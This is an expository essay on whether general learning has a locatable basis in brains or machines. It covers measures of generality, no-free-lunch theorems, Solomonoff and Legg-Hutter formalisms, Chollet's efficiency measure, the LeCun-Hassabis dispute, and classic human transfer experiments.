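# Domain-General Learning and Transfer: Does Generality Have a Locatable Basis in Brains or Machines?

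## What does it mean for a learning system to be general?

Domain-general learning is learning that works across very different kinds of tasks. A child learns grammar, arithmetic and the rules of card games with the same brain, and a single artificial network can now translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about what makes this possible. Charles Spearman noticed in the early 1900s that children who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he attributed this to a general mental ability. Jean Piaget described child development as the growth of general mechanisms that reshape knowledge of every kind. Others hold that the mind is closer to a collection of specialized mechanisms, each dealing with its own subject. Engineers who want to build a general system face a related question, because they must decide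 whether it needs a dedicated component to make it general.

A *domain* is a family of tasks that share content and rules, such as arithmetic, grammar or judging what other people think. A mechanism is *domain-general* if it is used in many domains or works well in them. Where one domain ends and another begins is partly a matter of choice (algebra and arithmetic could count as one domain or two), so any claim about generality depends somewhat on how its author groups tasks. *Transfer* is the effect of learning one task on learning or performing another. It is near if the tasks are alike, as when Spanish helps with Italian, and far if they are not, as when chess lessons are supposed to help with school mathematics. Transfer is negative if the earlier learning makes the other task harder. British drivers in France, for example, sometimes turn into the wrong lane. A system could have domain-general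 learning without transfer if it learned every task by the same method but started each one from scratch.

### Three senses of generality

People often mean different things when they call a system general. Buskell (2017, *Domains of generality*) found several non-equivalent notions of general intelligence in a single article on how it evolved. Three senses of generality matter here.

*Breadth* is how many kinds of task a system performs well. Chollet (2019) notes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter summarised some 70 definitions of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and breadth corresponds to the "wide range of environments". *Shared variance* is how far systems or people that do well on one test also do well on others. Spearman's g, a statistical factor extracted from such correlations,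 summarises it. *Learning efficiency* is how little experience a system needs to acquire a new skill.

The invented scores below, out of 100, pull the three apart.

| System | Arithmetic | Grammar | Mazes | Games needed to learn a new card game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 85 | 50,000 |
| B | 80 | 85 | 90 | 50,000 |
| C | 85 | 90 | 80 | 50 |
| D | 10 | 15 | 5 | 50 |
| E | 20 | 25 | 15 | 50,000 |
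| F | 30 | 35 | 25 | 50,000 |

With a pass mark of 60, only A, B and C are broad. Yet among these three, the correlation between any two tests is −0.5, so a system that does better on one test tends to do slightly worse on another. Among D, E and F, every correlation is 1, although all three fail every test. D has the lowest scores in the table but learns the card game a thousand times faster than A.

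Pooling all six systems raises every correlation between tests to about 0.99, though no system has changed. Shared variance is a property of a population and doesn't measure how general any one member is. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, make this objection to g and offer a measure for individuals instead. If ψ(h) is the share of tasks of difficulty h that an agent solves, its capability Ψ is the area under that curve, ∫ψ(h)dh. The spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫h·ψ(h)dh grows as the successes move towards harder tasks, and generality is 1/S. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty d and nothing beyond it has Ψ = d and M = d²/2, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite, however small d is. On this view, an assistant that can do only simple things,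 but can do them in every domain, is fully general but not very capable.

The measure can rate an agent with uneven scores across tasks as more general than one with steady scores. In the worked example, two agents both average 0.625 over six tasks. One gets a middling score on every task, while the other fails two outright. Because the tasks differ in difficulty, the uneven agent's scores reflect that it reliably solves the easy items and does worse on the hard ones, whereas the steady agent misses every item in one of the four subdomains.

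Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also gave 23 maze puzzles to 496 people. No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance in the results, but some individuals were very general by the new measure. The puzzles were all mazes, so this is generality within a narrow range. The measure also depends heavily on the difficulty scale. When the same researchers ranked 419 flower-classifying programs on two difficulty scales, a different program was the most general on each.

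Chollet is interested in learning efficiency. He argues that skill is poor evidence of intelligence because a developer can produce any amount of it with built-in knowledge or training data. His example is a lookup table that stores situations with the right action for each and responds to a new situation by finding the nearest stored one. Given unlimited data, the table could master any video game without becoming any better at generalising. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account how much those tasks differ from what it has already encountered. A later commentary, *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), accepts that this efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence as a whole reduces to it. That seems right, and it is a reason to keep the three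 senses separate rather than choose one.

### Learning a task and performing it

Learning efficiency concerns what a system could learn to do, while breadth and shared variance usually concern what it can already do. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call these potential and actual generality, and their experiments measured only the latter.

Skill at a task and a general ability to learn occur together in people, which makes them easy to confuse. As Chollet points out, nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and we can reasonably infer that the player can learn other things. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its skill may reflect only the intelligence of its programmers.

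The distinction between learning a skill and performing it matters most when researchers use damage to a system to infer what its parts do. If a stroke leaves an adult unable to do the arithmetic she learned at school, this is evidence about what she now needs to perform arithmetic. She may have learned it using a different part of her brain, whose role in arithmetic may have ended decades ago. To find out what learning requires, researchers have to observe a damaged system as it tries to learn something new. Much of the evidence on brains and machines comes from tests of existing skills, so it bears only on performance.

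### Fodor's modules

The best-known account of a specialised part comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists his nine marks of a module. A module deals with a restricted subject matter, operates automatically and fast, and gives consciousness little access to its intermediate steps. Its outputs are shallow, it has a fixed neural architecture, and it breaks down and develops in characteristic ways. The ninth and most important mark is informational encapsulation, which means that a module cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind while it works. In the standard example, the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with different arrowheads still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because that knowledge does not reach the visual system. To count as a module, a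 system needs most of the nine marks to an appreciable degree.

Fodor thought that perception and language were modular but general thought was not. He argued that belief formation cannot be encapsulated, because anything a person knows might bear on what she ought to believe next. He expected to find no distinct brain architecture where every process has access to all the information, so he was pessimistic about a neuroscience of thought. Later writers loosened the definition of modularity. Peter Carruthers, who argues that the whole mind is modular, including general thought, drops Fodor's strict form of encapsulation, and the word now covers much weaker claims. Here, a *module* is a part specialised for one domain that works largely independently of the rest.

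### Artificial networks in brief

An artificial neural network is a calculation with adjustable numbers called *weights*. Each unit, or *neuron*, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Engineers usually stack neurons in *layers*, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. During training, a procedure compares the network's output with the desired one and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, so what the network learns is stored in its weights.

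Most current language models are *transformers*, a design from 2017. Text enters a transformer as a sequence of word fragments, each represented by a list of numbers. Every layer contains *attention heads*. For each fragment, a head computes how relevant the preceding fragments are and mixes in information from the relevant ones. Ordinary neurons then process each fragment separately. Researchers can switch off a single head and leave the rest running, so heads are well suited to experiments.

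During *pretraining*, the network learns to predict the next fragment across an enormous and varied body of text, before it is used for or adapted to particular tasks. A pretrained model can then often pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. Given several words paired with their plurals in a made-up language, it may form the next plural correctly. This *in-context learning* changes none of the weights, which complicates the division between learning and performing. A researcher who disables part of a trained network and then gives it an unfamiliar task with examples is testing a kind of learning, but the experiment provides little evidence about how the network acquired that ability in pretraining.

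### Where a basis for generality could lie

There are four main possible explanations for why a system is general in any of the three senses, and more than one could apply to the same system.

A system's generality might come from a *dedicated component*, a bounded part whose specific job is to make the system general. Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, discuss such a design by the AI researcher Pei Wang, in which one general mechanism integrates and runs specialised programs as tools. Removing that mechanism should leave the tools able to do their familiar jobs, but the system would lose its flexibility with unfamiliar problems in every domain at once. Equal damage elsewhere in the system should not have this effect.

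A *distributed basis* is a cause spread over many parts, or one that lies in how they connect. Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and jump well, so scores on athletic tests would correlate, but fitness emerges from many interdependent factors and no single organ produces it. Serpico and Frixione favour this kind of account of human intelligence. If they are right, a small injury almost anywhere should reduce generality slightly, and the loss should grow with the amount of damage. Some places may still matter more than others because many connections pass through them, so a severe loss after one injury would not prove that a dedicated component exists.

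A single *learning rule* may instead operate throughout the system, changing connections in the same way whatever the input. Removing a region would destroy what that region had learned but leave the rest able to learn, perhaps even to relearn the lost skill. An experimenter would have to disable the rule everywhere to abolish generality. New learning should then stop while old skills survive, so tests of old skills alone would miss the effect.

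The last possibility is that generality lies in *what the system learned from varied data*, which might include knowledge and procedures that many tasks can reuse. Cutting out a part would then remove whatever training happened to put there, and the effects could differ between two networks of identical design. A more informative experiment would be to train the same system on narrow data and see whether it still generalises. Training might also produce a compact mechanism that serves many tasks. An experimenter could find this mechanism by removing it, but could not tell from the removal whether it came from a designer, evolution or the data.

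### Kinds of evidence

There are several grades of evidence for any of these, and *correlation* is the weakest. Test scores may correlate with each other, or with a feature of the brain such as its size, for many reasons other than a shared mechanism. *Activation* is a more specific kind of correlation, between what a part does and what the whole system is doing at that moment. Brain scans show that certain frontal and parietal regions, called the multiple-demand network, are active during many different difficult tasks. But a region can be active without contributing to performance on the task. Neurologists call this the causality gap of brain imaging, and *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* uses the phrase in arguing for renewed study of brain damage.

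A *lesion* is damage to part of a brain, and *ablation* is the deliberate disabling of part of an artificial network. Both are interventions, so they can show that a part makes a difference, but they are far from perfect. Siddiqi, Kording and colleagues (2022) graded methods by causal strength in *Causal mapping of human brain function* and gave natural lesions, such as strokes, 4.5 out of 6.5, according to *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*. One difficulty is that natural damage doesn't have neat boundaries. Modern scans of the lesions that Paul Broca described in the nineteenth century showed that the damage was larger than he had reported and lay nearer the midline, according to *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions*.

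If a lesion harms ability A and spares ability B, that is a dissociation, but A may just be the harder of the two and suffer first from any damage. A *double dissociation* adds a second lesion, elsewhere, that harms B and spares A, so difficulty alone can't explain the pattern. *Methods matter*, a primer on interference techniques, presents this as an especially good ground for inferring a causal link. To identify a component dedicated to generality, it would be useful to find one injury that impairs solving unfamiliar problems across many domains and spares a practised skill such as speech, and another injury that does the reverse.

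The classical method of damaging one place at a time can mislead. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tested it on a tiny network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and about 1,650 for a person. They deleted each neuron and each connection in turn. Deleting neuron 0, along with all 11 of its connections, made almost no difference, but deleting only its connection to itself did more harm than deleting any other connection.

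Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed many combinations of parts and averaged each part's contribution across them to get its Shapley value. Neuron 0 now ranked as the most influential. For some pairs of parts, removing one disrupted performance, and removing the other as well restored it. Similarly, in the Sprague effect, a second brain injury partly reverses the deficit from an earlier one. The network's weights stayed fixed throughout, so the study tested performance, not learning. But if single deletions can misrank the parts of a network this small, finding no effect from deleting one brain region or one attention head in a large transformer is weak evidence that the part does nothing.

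*Sufficiency* is the most demanding test. Researchers use lesions and ablations to check whether an ability suffers when a part is missing. To test sufficiency, they put the part into a system that lacks the ability and check whether the system gains it. They can attempt this directly in artificial networks by copying a component's weights or activity from one network or run into another. In brains, they can stimulate a region and sometimes produce a movement or sensation, but nobody can transplant a candidate mechanism for general learning from one person to another and see whether the recipient learns faster.

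## Can any learner be general?

Some AI researchers argue that a truly general learner is mathematically impossible. They usually cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. According to these theorems, all learning methods predict unseen cases equally well on average across all possible problems. The mathematics is sound, but it's less clear what this average has to do with the problems that people and machines face.

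### Three inputs and eight labellings

Suppose there are only three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, and the correct label for each is yes or no. They could be three species of mushroom, labelled by whether they are edible. A learner sees the labels of *a* and *b* in training and has to predict the label of *c*. There are 2³ = 8 possible labellings, and we assume for now that they are all equally likely.

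The table compares three learners. The repeater predicts that *c* has the same label as *b*, the contrarian predicts the opposite label, and the optimist always predicts yes.

| True labels of *a*, *b*, *c* | Repeater | Contrarian | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | right | wrong | right |
| yes, yes, no | wrong | right | wrong |
| yes, no, yes | wrong | right | right |
| yes, no, no | right | wrong | wrong |
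| no, yes, yes | right | wrong | right |
| no, yes, no | wrong | right | wrong |
| no, no, yes | wrong | right | right |
| no, no, no | right | wrong | wrong |

Every learner, however clever, predicts the label of *c* correctly for four of the eight possible labellings. Once a learner has seen the labels of *a* and *b*, two labellings remain, and they differ only in the label of *c*. Any prediction is right for exactly one of them.

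Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the general result. For any two learners, the first makes fewer errors on unseen cases in as many possible problems as the second does. Cross-validation, for example, tests several candidate methods on held-back data and keeps the best. Keeping the worst instead ("anti-cross-validation") does equally well over all possible problems. The result depends on counting each answer as right or wrong. Wolpert notes that some methods can have an advantage under other scoring rules. If answers are scored by the squared error of a stated probability, for instance, always answering "50%" gives a penalty of 0.25 per case, while a confident guess averages 0.5. But this only rewards caution, and the cautious learner still has no information about *c*.

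Assuming equal probabilities is questionable because it amounts to tossing a fair coin for each label, so *a* and *b* carry no information about *c*. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, say that this effectively assumes learning is impossible. They take the theorems to show, more modestly, that no method can learn every problem from data alone. A method also needs an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. Many standard methods take this bias as a separate input, a set of candidate rules that the user supplies. Such a method can be general in that it accepts any set of rules, but each application is specialised.

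In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert describes the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool, not as a claim about the world. His main point is that a learner's expected performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it will meet. Expected performance is the sum of the learner's performance on each possible problem, weighted by the probability of that problem. So anyone who claims that a method is good is also making a claim about which problems are likely. Observing that real problems are not uniformly distributed isn't enough to show that a method is good, because their actual distribution might favour the contrarian.

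### When simple labellings are more likely

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a bias toward simpler hypotheses. He measured the complexity of a hypothesis by the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it, now called its Kolmogorov complexity, K. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas most irregular strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves. Solomonoff's prior gives a hypothesis h a probability proportional to 2^(−K(h)), so each additional bit of complexity halves the probability.

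In the mushroom example, suppose that "all yes" and "all no" each take two fewer bits to describe than any of the six mixed labellings. Each is then four times as likely as a mixed one, so the two uniform labellings have probability 4/14 each and the mixed ones 1/14 each. The repeater is now right with probability 10/14, or about 71%. The contrarian falls to 29% and the optimist stays at 50%. A learner that has seen two edible mushrooms should be 80% confident that the third is edible too. If the first two labels differ, it still has no basis for a prediction.

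Nothing in the data justified this change. If we had instead made each mixed labelling four times as likely as a uniform one, the contrarian would have scored about 62% and the repeater 38%. The choice of programming language matters too. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is negligible for large data sets but can determine which labelling is simplest when there are only three labels. For example, "yes, no, yes" would be the simplest of the eight labellings in a language with a one-symbol command for it.

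The usual defence of the prior is Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) point out that intelligence tests already rely on it. Nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers, but gives 58 next. This is evidence about what people count as intelligent, not proof that the world is simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence.

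### Do real problems share a bias?

Whether the world suits such a bias is partly an empirical question. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that it does, and that neural networks have roughly the right bias for it.

Goldblum and colleagues start from the fact that uniformly random data almost never compress. The chance that a random string has a description at least 20 bits shorter is below two in a million. Real data sets compress well, including the labels a learner has to predict. They used trained networks to compress the labels of several tables of data and two collections of photographs, and in most cases the compressed labels were much smaller than a direct listing. They could therefore reject, with very high confidence, the hypothesis that those labels were random.

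Compressibility matters because it limits how far a learner's performance can drop on new data. If a learner finds a rule h from n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error in training + √[(K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the error rate of a rule that takes 1,000 bits to describe can be at most about 19 percentage points higher on new data than in training. For a rule of 100 bits, the limit is about 6 points. This is consistent with Wolpert, because if labels were random, no short rule would fit a large training set, and the training error would stay near chance.

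Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether the bias carries over between domains. They turned each row of tables about subjects such as online clicks and flight delays into a small image, with one pixel per feature, and gave these images to networks designed for vision. Neighbouring pixels were not meaningfully related, so the networks' built-in assumptions about images did not help. The networks still predicted well, and the simplicity of the rules they learned accounted for most of their performance.

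Language models favour simplicity as well. The researchers generated number sequences from short formulas and found that the probability GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially as its formula grew longer. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, with random weights, produced simple repeating sequences more often than complex ones. In Wolpert's terms, these results are evidence about both sides of the alignment between problems and learner.

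But people assembled these data sets because they expected to find something predictable in them, so we can infer little from them about problems that nobody has thought worth studying. Wolpert also objects that guarantees of this kind average over the training sets a learner might have received, whereas we need to know how well it will do given the one it did receive. Deriving the second from the first requires an assumption about which problems are likely. Doing better than chance in many domains is also much easier than being the best in each. A preference for simplicity may explain how one learner beats chance on both photographs and flight delays, but a specialist with extra knowledge of flights could still predict the delays better.

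### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter used Solomonoff's prior to turn their informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

Here π is the agent, which chooses each action based on everything it has observed so far. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's *universal intelligence*.

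The weights fall so quickly that an environment that takes 30 bits to describe counts about a millionth as much as one that takes 10. Legg and Hutter therefore rate the chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic agent that keeps a table of which actions were rewarded after which observations. Deep Blue excels in one fairly complex environment and is useless in nearly all the simple ones, while the basic agent makes some progress in most of them.

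This measure weights environments unequally, so the no-free-lunch theorems don't make it meaningless. It couldn't give infinitely many environments the same positive weight anyway, because the total would be infinite. With Solomonoff's weights, there is a best possible agent, which Hutter called AIXI.

However, nobody can compute Υ exactly. To find K(μ), we would have to check whether any shorter program also produces μ. Some of these programs run forever, and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance. AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a practical test that approximates Υ. Any such test has to sample a finite number of environments and use a particular reference language, so it reintroduces choices that the theory was meant to avoid.

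### Chollet's learning efficiency

Universal intelligence rewards performance and ignores how much knowledge the designer built in. Chollet's 2019 definition charges for that knowledge. Schematically, a system's intelligence over a set of tasks is the average over those tasks of

ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E).

In this expression, θ is the skill level that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value we place on reaching it. C is a curriculum, or one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system to skill level θ, so a system that often fails to learn gets a lower score.

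The other terms are measured against the shortest program that solves the task. P (*priors*) is the share of that program's information that the system had before training. E (*experience*) is the relevant new information it received during training, measured on the same scale. GD (*generalisation difficulty*) is the share of the solution that neither the system's starting state nor the simplest program that performed perfectly in training would supply.

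Suppose the shortest solution is 100 bits long. A learner starts with 20 of those bits, takes in 30 more from training, and faces a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Its ratio is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. If a second learner needs so much repetition that its experience comes to 0.8, with everything else equal, its ratio is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. A program with the whole solution built in has a generalisation difficulty of zero, so its ratio is also zero.

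Generalisation difficulty also shows where a preference for simplicity can fail. In Chollet's example, the point −0.75 is labelled false and 0.15 is labelled true. The simplest rule is that only positive numbers are true, but this rule gets the next point wrong, because −0.1 is also labelled true. A longer program that stores the earlier points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future sometimes means keeping information that seemed unnecessary given earlier data.

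All these quantities depend on shortest programs, so Chollet's measure is no easier to compute exactly than Legg and Hutter's. As a practical substitute, he uses a set of visual puzzles called ARC. He denies that there is one correct set of tasks. Someone has to choose the values ω, and he recommends using the tasks that matter to people. He calls human intelligence general, but only in a limited sense. For example, people are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than they would by always going to the farthest remaining point.

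### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there was no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and our impression of being general is an illusion. One of his examples was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't remember enough of the possible continuations.

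Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he called brains "extremely general" and said that such an architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found people's invention of chess more remarkable than their imperfect play.

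According to Fortune (2026), LeCun and Hassabis both told audiences at Davos that January that current systems fell short of human intelligence, so the argument wasn't really about how good machines were at the time. In February, LeCun and three co-authors set out the case against generality at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people call themselves general only because they define generality by what people can do, and that even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only relative to other humans.

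Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that an intelligence covering all computable tasks isn't feasible. The theorem doesn't seem to support this conclusion. It concerns an average that weights all problems equally, while Legg and Hutter's definition of universal intelligence weights them unequally. A universal agent in Legg and Hutter's sense is out of reach because of the computation it would need, not because of the theorem. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each one. That would follow if every task needed its own share, but tasks with a common structure can use the same machinery, and a system can devote less energy to unlikely tasks.

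The theorem does support a weaker version of their claim. Any learner, including a person, that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others. In this sense human intelligence is specialised, but so is every other learner that can learn anything. The theorem therefore can't be used to determine whether people are more or less specialised than a chess program. That comparison requires a particular set of tasks and a standard for passing them. Carlsen's losses to computers show that human skill at chess has a low ceiling, not that human intelligence is narrow. The longest-route problem is better evidence for LeCun, because people's performance collapses after a small change to a familiar task.

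Goldfeder and colleagues also say, correctly, that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. Forty yes-or-no features give about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, and so 2^(1.1 trillion) possible labellings. A learner with a billion bits of memory can distinguish at most 2^(1 billion) of them. Almost all the labellings it misses are random tables with no pattern. Nobody could learn those from a sample, so our inability to do so doesn't seem like much of a limitation.

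### What Turing-completeness adds

Hassabis's claim rests on the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. A system is *Turing-complete* if, with enough memory, it could carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. A system can't learn a solution it can't represent, however much data it receives, and a Turing-complete system doesn't have that particular limitation.

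However, Turing-completeness doesn't help a learner choose between solutions. A learner that can represent all eight labellings of the mushrooms still scores 50% on the third mushroom when the labellings are equally likely. Ordinary programming languages are Turing-complete, but they don't learn anything by themselves. The condition "given enough time, memory and data" also hides most of the problem, because a lookup table is perfect too when the data cover every case, as when a learner sees all three mushrooms. People are impressive because they learn so much from data that leave most cases uncovered, and this depends on their inductive bias.

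The claim that one computable learner could learn anything computable is false if taken literally. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, we can write a second program that runs the first and always outputs the opposite digit. The resulting sequence is computable, but the first program gets every digit wrong. A different program could predict this sequence, and the same hardware could run it, so Hassabis may only mean that the architecture could support a suitable learner for each problem. That much weaker claim doesn't explain how the system would find the right learner.

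Real brains and networks are also finite. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers are not Turing-complete, even when they write out their reasoning, because they can take only a limited amount of text into account. Extra memory helps, just as pencil and paper help someone multiply ten-digit numbers. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly reply to Hassabis that a brain under real constraints handles few of the possible problems, whatever it could do with unlimited memory.

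Hassabis had already conceded that finite systems specialise, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can quickly learn a wide range of things, so the remaining disagreement is largely about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the term with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which could learn to outperform people at any human task and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. They don't define "useful", but the goal needs some such restriction to be coherent, and the restriction resembles Hassabis's distinction between general and universal.

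A more practical dispute concerns what to build. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to do worse at each task than a specialist, unless it develops specialised parts of its own. Whether it does worse depends on how much the tasks have in common and how much capacity the system has, neither of which follows from the no-free-lunch theorem. A network with no internal divisions could be as broad as a set of specialists with a program that assigns tasks to them, and both would need a bias that fits their tasks.

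## How far does learning transfer in people?

Learning one task should make it easier to learn others that share some of its structure. Many nineteenth-century teachers went further, defending Latin and geometry as exercise for the mind that would strengthen memory and reasoning for any later purpose. The American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this idea at the start of the twentieth century, and researchers have argued about transfer ever since.

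### Identical elements

*The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901) describes an experiment in which six people guessed the areas of about 125 pieces of paper. The pieces included rectangles, triangles, circles and irregular shapes, and the subjects could look at three reference squares of known size. They then practised on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, checking the true area after each guess. Some made as many as two thousand guesses. After practising, they judged the original pieces again without feedback. The table gives each person's average error after practice as a percentage of the error before it, so 100 means no change. Some of the figures for J. W. and W. are approximate.

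| Subject | Practice rectangles, with feedback | Test rectangles, no feedback | Other shapes, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| T. | 31 | 67 | 70 |
| Be. | 45 | 29 | 19 |
| Br. | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| J. W. | 77 | 111 | 175 |
| W. | 83 | 26 | 118 |
| E. B. | 8 | 42 | 75 |

Five of the six did better on the test rectangles than on the other shapes, and two of them got worse at judging other shapes. The first column probably understates the benefit of practice because it compares roughly the first hundred guesses with the last hundred, and people improved most within the first twenty or so.

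Thorndike and Woodworth found that accuracy was uneven even within the practised task. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for pieces of 41 square centimetres, but only 3.1 for pieces of 42. With only ten guesses at each size, that difference could easily be luck. But in four of the six sets of results they examined, such jumps were too common to be plausibly explained by chance.

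They concluded that practice at one task probably improves another only where the two contain *identical elements*. Someone who has learned what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can judge a triangle's area against the same mental standard. Be., the exception in the table, had noticed a tendency to guess wrong in one direction and learned to correct for it, a correction that helps with any shape.

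The third article in the series describes similar experiments with words. One subject spent about 250 minutes marking the verbs in English texts. The subject's time fell from 617 to 431 seconds and errors fell from 22 to 11. On other parts of speech, the subject's time barely changed, from 42 minutes 36 seconds to 40 minutes 55 seconds, and errors rose from 15 to 50. Five other people practised marking words that contained both *e* and *s*. Their accuracy on other pairs of letters improved most for *e* with *r* and *s* with *p*, which each include a practised letter.

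Thorndike and Woodworth also tested eight people twice with no practice in between. This group took 5 to 14% less time on the second test, although they missed more words. Some of the apparent transfer in the trained group could therefore come from taking the test again.

These experiments were small, and Thorndike and Woodworth called them rough, claiming only to show general tendencies. They are still good evidence that practice at "observation" or "attention" doesn't improve a single faculty of that name. However, the theory of identical elements is hard to refute, because nobody has to say in advance what counts as an element. Even a habit as general as correcting one's own bias counts as one. Psychologists have since built computer models in which the elements are small processing steps, so two tasks with nothing in common on the surface can still share some of them.

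Thorndike and Woodworth also pointed out that their experiments measured how well people performed the second task, not how quickly they could improve at it. Practice on the first task might leave someone no better at the second to begin with but able to learn it faster.

### The radiation problem

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a story, then a problem on a different subject whose solution has the same structure. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but mines on the roads to it will explode under a large force, though not under a small one. He divides his army into small groups that converge from all sides. In the problem, a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays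 at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet.

When students could reread the story and knew that it might help, 76% thought of converging rays, compared with 8% of those who had no story. The figure was 49% for a story with a similar solution but a less similar problem.

In the fourth experiment, students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones for what they thought was a memory test, and were then given the radiation problem. Of the 12 students told that one of the stories might contain a hint, 11 solved it. Only three of the 15 who weren't told did, and two of those three gave partial solutions and said they hadn't considered using the stories. Forgetting can't explain the difference, since the two groups recalled about 32 and 34 of the fortress story's 43 statements.

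Fewer distractions may help. In the fifth experiment, students read only the fortress story, and 43% found the solution before any hint, rising to 76% in total after the hint. Pedone (2001) reports that in this line of research, typically about 10% of people succeed with no story and 30% with a story but no hint, and roughly another 50% succeed after a hint. Bauernschmidt replicated the benefit of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

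Gick and Holyoak's students could use an abstract structure from a remote subject when given a hint, but without one they usually failed to notice that they had such a structure. This is a problem for a simple version of the identical-elements theory, because the story and the problem shared the same elements whether or not students received the hint. Shared elements help only if the learner thinks of the earlier task at the right moment. The hint also made the search unrealistically easy. A student with three stories in mind can try each in turn, but nobody can do this with everything they have ever learned.

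Noticing a resemblance can also mislead people. In another experiment, students first came up with their own ways to capture the fortress. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups down one road in succession, ten later suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with three of the other 21. Spreading the rays out over time doesn't work, because they still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally.

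### How far is far?

The students did the fortress and tumour tasks in the same setting, on paper and only a few minutes apart, so this was less of a far transfer than the difference in subject makes it seem. A manager who applied the fortress story to a problem at work ten years later would have shown much farther transfer.

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argue that debates about far transfer have made little progress because researchers compare studies that differ in too many ways. They propose nine dimensions. Three describe what transfers: the kind of skill (a fixed procedure or a general principle, for instance), how the researcher measures the change in performance, and how much the learner has to remember unaided. The other six describe how much the context changes:

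- the *knowledge domain*, such as warfare or medicine
- the *physical context*, such as a classroom or a home
- the *temporal context*, or how much time passes
- the *functional context*, such as whether the task feels like schoolwork or play
- the *social context*, such as working alone or in a group
- the *modality*, such as writing or speech.

The area experiment tested near transfer on all six dimensions. Subjects judged the areas of paper shapes before and after practice, with the same instructions and in the same domain. Even so, much of the benefit of practice disappeared when the shapes were different.

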